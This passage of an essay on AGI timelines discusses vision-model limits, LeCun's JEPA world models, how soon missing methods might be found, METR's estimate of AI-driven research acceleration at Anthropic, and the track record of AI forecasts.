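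In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a good explanation of why models don't use the information. They showed models a shape and asked which of four others matched it. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 99.7% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars, but only 57.1% with random squiggles. Directly comparing the model's internal representations identified the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy on squiggles fell to 37.7%, because it described them in words that didn't fit and then reasoned from those descriptions. This may also be why extra reasoning helps so little with vision questions.

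In the same experiment, teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles improved their matching. Training them on the comparison itself improved it more, without relying on names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a shortcut and that their architecture doesn't prevent them from comparing pictures properly.

Developers can also reward seeing separately from reasoning. Ordinary RLVR rewards a model for a right answer even if it misread the diagram. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) trained the two skills separately in a 3-billion-parameter model. On questions about what geometry diagrams show, this method got about 2.5% more right than the best rival method.

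Poor vision, inconsistency and little physical experience don't seem to be permanent barriers, and poor vision limits some jobs much more than it limits reasoning. OpenAI says its models are unsuitable for interpreting CT scans, so they can't yet do a radiologist's work, but analyzing a contract dispute hardly requires vision. Many subjects fall in between, such as history, which uses maps, and engineering, which uses drawings. A model that misreads a map or drawing may reason correctly from a false premise.

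### LeCun's case for learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that understanding how the physical world behaves may require more fundamental advances than better vision, as Khoja and Hiscott note. On this view, human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what one's own actions would change. Children build such a model by watching and acting long before they can read.

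LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison shows that text isn't the only rich source of data, but it doesn't measure how much a child learns from each byte. A kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation.

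A model could learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but most of that effort would be wasted. When a glass falls off a table, anyone can predict that it will break, but nobody can predict where each splinter will land. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. In simplified form, training minimises

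‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

x is the part of a video that the model receives, and y is a part that is hidden during training. The encoder E turns x into a list of numbers, the model's abstract state. Ē does the same for y, and P predicts the second state from the first. The error is the distance between the predicted state and the actual one, so the model can leave the splinters out of its abstract states if they are unpredictable. A language model, by contrast, has to assign a probability to every possible next word.

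A model could predict perfectly without learning anything about the videos if it gave every video the same state. To discourage this, the V-JEPA models use a slowly updated copy of E as Ē, instead of training Ē directly.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the best-known large-scale test of the idea. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that V-JEPA 2 identified 77.3% of the movements in a standard set of clips. When it predicted the next action in kitchen videos, its five guesses included the right one about 40% of the time.

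Meta then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how an arm's movements would change the state. The system plans by comparing different sequences of movements. It chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then plans again. It controlled real robot arms without a reward or any training on the particular tasks.

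This is good evidence that a machine can learn useful physical knowledge from video. Because so little of the data involved a robot, it is also evidence against the stronger claim that a machine has to learn mainly by acting. But handling objects on a table is very different from reasoning about a statute, and V-JEPA 2 provides no evidence that lacking such training harms a language model's legal or historical reasoning. LeCun, who left Meta to start a company based on world models, also has a stake in the answer, as Sutskever does in his.

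### Does reasoning require a body?

People with little sight or movement can reason as well as anyone. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. People born blind learn a great deal about colour from conversation alone. These cases show that no particular sense is essential to reasoning, but not that a mind could do without all of them, since Saunderson could still hear, touch and walk around.

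Models can also learn from text much of what people learn through physical experience. Accident reports, repair manuals and novels describe how things fall, break and get in the way. Current models can process images too, so they don't depend on text alone. Astra even wrote small programs that modelled the game worlds it explored, although those worlds were far simpler than a kitchen. Text is weakest on what people seldom write down, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

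A third reply comes from robotics. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini, adding physical movements to the model's outputs. That a language model can be a good starting point for a robot suggests it has some useful grasp of the physical world. However, such systems still need demonstrations of physical tasks, which supports LeCun's view that text leaves something out.

What it leaves out probably matters a great deal to a plumber, a surgeon or a nurse lifting a patient, and little to someone working out whether an email waived a deadline. But some reasoning on paper also depends on physical sense. A lawyer may have to judge whether a driver could have seen a cyclist from a junction, and a military historian whether an army could have crossed a river in March. Researchers could test whether models lack this sense by giving models and people written testimony with physically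 impossible details. If models missed many more of these details than people did, LeCun's objection would apply to legal and historical reasoning as well as to robots.

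## If a method is missing, how soon might it be found?

LeCun thinks AI lacks a world model, Patel thinks it lacks learning on the job, and Sutskever thinks it lacks whatever lets people generalise so well. These claims don't by themselves show that AGI is far off, though people often treat them as forecasts that it is. A sceptic also has to argue that finding the missing method will take a long time. Patel, for example, guessed that human-level continual learning was only five to ten years away.

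Reasoning models are the best recent example of a search that ended quickly. At the start of 2024, no published method made language models good at very hard mathematics. OpenAI released o1 that September. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 2% in November to 24% in December, with o3. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 26 months after o1 came out.

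The general pace changed less. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days but was now doubling every 135. It would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.5-fold at the new one. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was possible, and noted that much heavier reinforcement learning hadn't produced any very large jumps.

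OpenAI built its method partly from existing ideas. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers already knew that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. The hard part was making the two work together at scale. Rubrics, debate and agents' notes might combine in a similar way. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's method only when the company had a product to release, so "no known method" means only that no method is public.

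But we remember reasoning models because the search for them succeeded. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago and still have no general cure. Nobody has a reliable way to predict whether an obstacle that looks immovable will be overcome soon or last for decades.

### A calculation with two disputed inputs

Let c be the chance that present methods, with more scale and ordinary improvements, are enough for AGI. Let a be the chance of AGI by some date if they are enough. Let b be the chance by the same date if they aren't, in which case someone has to find the missing method and make it work in time. The total is

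P = c·a + (1 − c)·b

The numbers here are invented. An optimist might put c at 40%, a at 80% and b at 40%, which gives 0.32 + 0.24, or 56%. A sceptic who puts c at 10%, a at 80% and b at 10% gets 0.08 + 0.09, or 17%. They agree about a, so one can change the other two inputs separately:

| | b = 40% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| c = 40% | 56% | 38% |
| c = 10% | 44% | 17% |

Most of the public argument is about c, but the optimist's total falls more if the sceptic's value is used for b (18 points) than for c (12 points). For someone who already puts c at 10%, b has nine times the weight of a. Even a sceptic who is right about transfer, over-optimisation and the rest of the case against present methods needs an estimate of b to make a forecast.

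The best-known survey on the question also leaves out b. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a poll in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That is a low estimate of c, but someone could share it and still expect a new approach within five years. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. Respondents who doubted ever larger pretrained models were probably right, but companies no longer build those. The AI Security Institute found more optimism about scaling, but it conducted interviews rather than a poll.

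### Is AI speeding up the search?

If AI helps with AI research, b should rise. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

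The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast using the 1.9 figure (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72), or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4 figure.

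*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and that is the part a sceptic would most want to read. Mowshowitz also concedes that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. There is good evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up, but the size of the speed-up is very uncertain.

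OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. The 46% unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks comes from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, and was up from 23% in March. On tasks that take a person four to eight hours, unaided success rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These are averages, and success rates vary widely between types of task.

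Researchers are using these agents. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November instalment the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. Spending measures effort, but a company can spend a great deal on experiments that produce nothing useful.

### Testing ideas and having them

Finding a missing method takes an idea, but people had already specified most of the tasks in both companies' figures. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

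Speeding up only part of the work has a ceiling. If AI makes a fraction f of research s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If coding is half of the work and AI makes coding eight times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 2. Readers raised this limit in response to an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's researchers. One reader described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

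AI has done poorly so far in direct tests of whether it can supply the ideas. Owen and Bye's models and Maier's agents produced little, and Epoch AI found that the best models reused existing ideas. The main counterevidence is the 3-SAT algorithm, whose core Claude found unaided. Models can evidently make discoveries when a proof checker can immediately verify their results.

AI research is partly like that. A program can measure whether a training trick lowers costs or raises scores in mathematics. A better method for legal or historical reasoning is harder to recognise, because people have to grade the results. But comparing two finished methods might take only a few hundred grades, whereas training takes millions. If lawyers graded 200 memos blind at an hour each, a comparison would take 200 hours. A company could afford dozens of these comparisons a year but not thousands, so its agents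 would need good judgement about which methods to try, which they have lacked.

Even partial help from AI should raise b. Suppose the search had a 10% chance of success each year at its old pace, or 34% over four years. Doubling the pace of the whole search would raise the four-year chance to 57%, and doubling the pace of only half the work would raise it to 43%. AI wouldn't raise b if it sped up only work that wasn't holding the search back, such as running more experiments when researchers need a different kind of experiment.

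### The forecasts of autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published the revisions to its AGI forecasts, so outsiders can follow how the evidence changed its dates. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI transforms its own development. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

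| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

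*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman researcher passes a similar test against the world's best human researchers. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates only slightly but changed the method. The new method takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and extrapolates the remainder from its doubling time. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5. If that doubled every six months, it would reach 2 after a year, and programmers would be three times as fast as without AI.

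Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the November change. They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher will arrive. Extrapolation gave July or September 2027 based on the recent growth in AI's research taste, late 2027 based on the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, and mid 2028 based on how much faster staff say AI makes them. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

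The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so if the true speed-up from AI were 1.3, several of the dates would move later. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to move the date earlier, but also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had been wrong.

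The forecast in the last row of the table also assumes that AI would go from superhuman AI research, a field with many measurable results, to superhuman work in other fields. To outdo the best lawyers and historians before 2028 as well, AI would need either skills that transfer from that research or a new method that the automated researchers found within months. Anyone who doubts that AI can find such methods can accept the forecast for research and reject the one for everything else.

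Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. That would test the ability that agents seem to lack. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Chollet had already brought his forecast forward after Astra's games.

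These forecasts differ more than their dates suggest. Legg's is for AI that can do what people typically can, while the AI Futures Project's is for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Yet the 65% chance Legg gives the easier target only equals the top of the range the group gives the harder one. Hassabis and Legg also gave judgements without publishing calculations, so outsiders cannot see which inputs to dispute.

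### What past underestimates imply

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated AI progress, contrary to the usual complaint that AI forecasters are too optimistic. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months happened in six to 18 months.

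| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
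| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The 2054 estimate came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd gave the same kind of event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics. This forecasting error is the most relevant one for anyone who thinks a new method is far off, because the forecasters relied on much the same intuition.

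But the least accurate forecasts were about mathematics and code, where a machine can check the answer. Forecasters were roughly right that the wider economy would not change much yet. So the record is good evidence that people underestimate progress on checkable tasks, but only weak evidence that they underestimate it in law or strategy. None of the questions were about when somebody would find a new training method, so there is no track record for b.

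The ten misses also share a cause, so they are closer to one miss than to ten. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says his forecasts often fell midway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters who have already made this correction shouldn't move their dates earlier again for the same reason.

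Shorter-range forecasts did well even before that. Epoch AI found that in a survey about where benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close for software and computer use. It was far too low only on a cybersecurity test, where it missed by 20 points.

Whether people expect too much or too little of AI also depends on the period examined. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that AI's history of hype should make forecasters more cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of 352 AI scientists with what happened over the next six years, and judged their expectations for 32 milestones "just right" overall. Correcting for hype in 2016 would have made those forecasts less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled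 predictions had come true by September. These were among the most prominent public claims, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so the result reflects bold claims more than forecasters in general.

A better lesson from the record is to widen the range. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people questions about the state of AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges differed so much that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Someone who doubts present methods should therefore be wary of any value of b in the calculation above that implies high confidence, whether it is 2% or 90%.

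### Who gains from which date?

Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates because this helps them attract investors and staff. OpenAI's early date is also part of its plan, as it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some sceptics, including Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus, have a stake in the opposite view.

The forecasters in between have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and a date in 2027 makes that case more urgent. But it has published revisions that moved its dates later, which a group that only wanted to alarm people would have avoided. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that he had been too cautious suits his thesis. He did, however, publish the numbers he got wrong.

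A company can also have reasons to play down its progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can gain from sounding fast to investors and slow to regulators, so outsiders can't tell from its financial interest which way to adjust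 its numbers.
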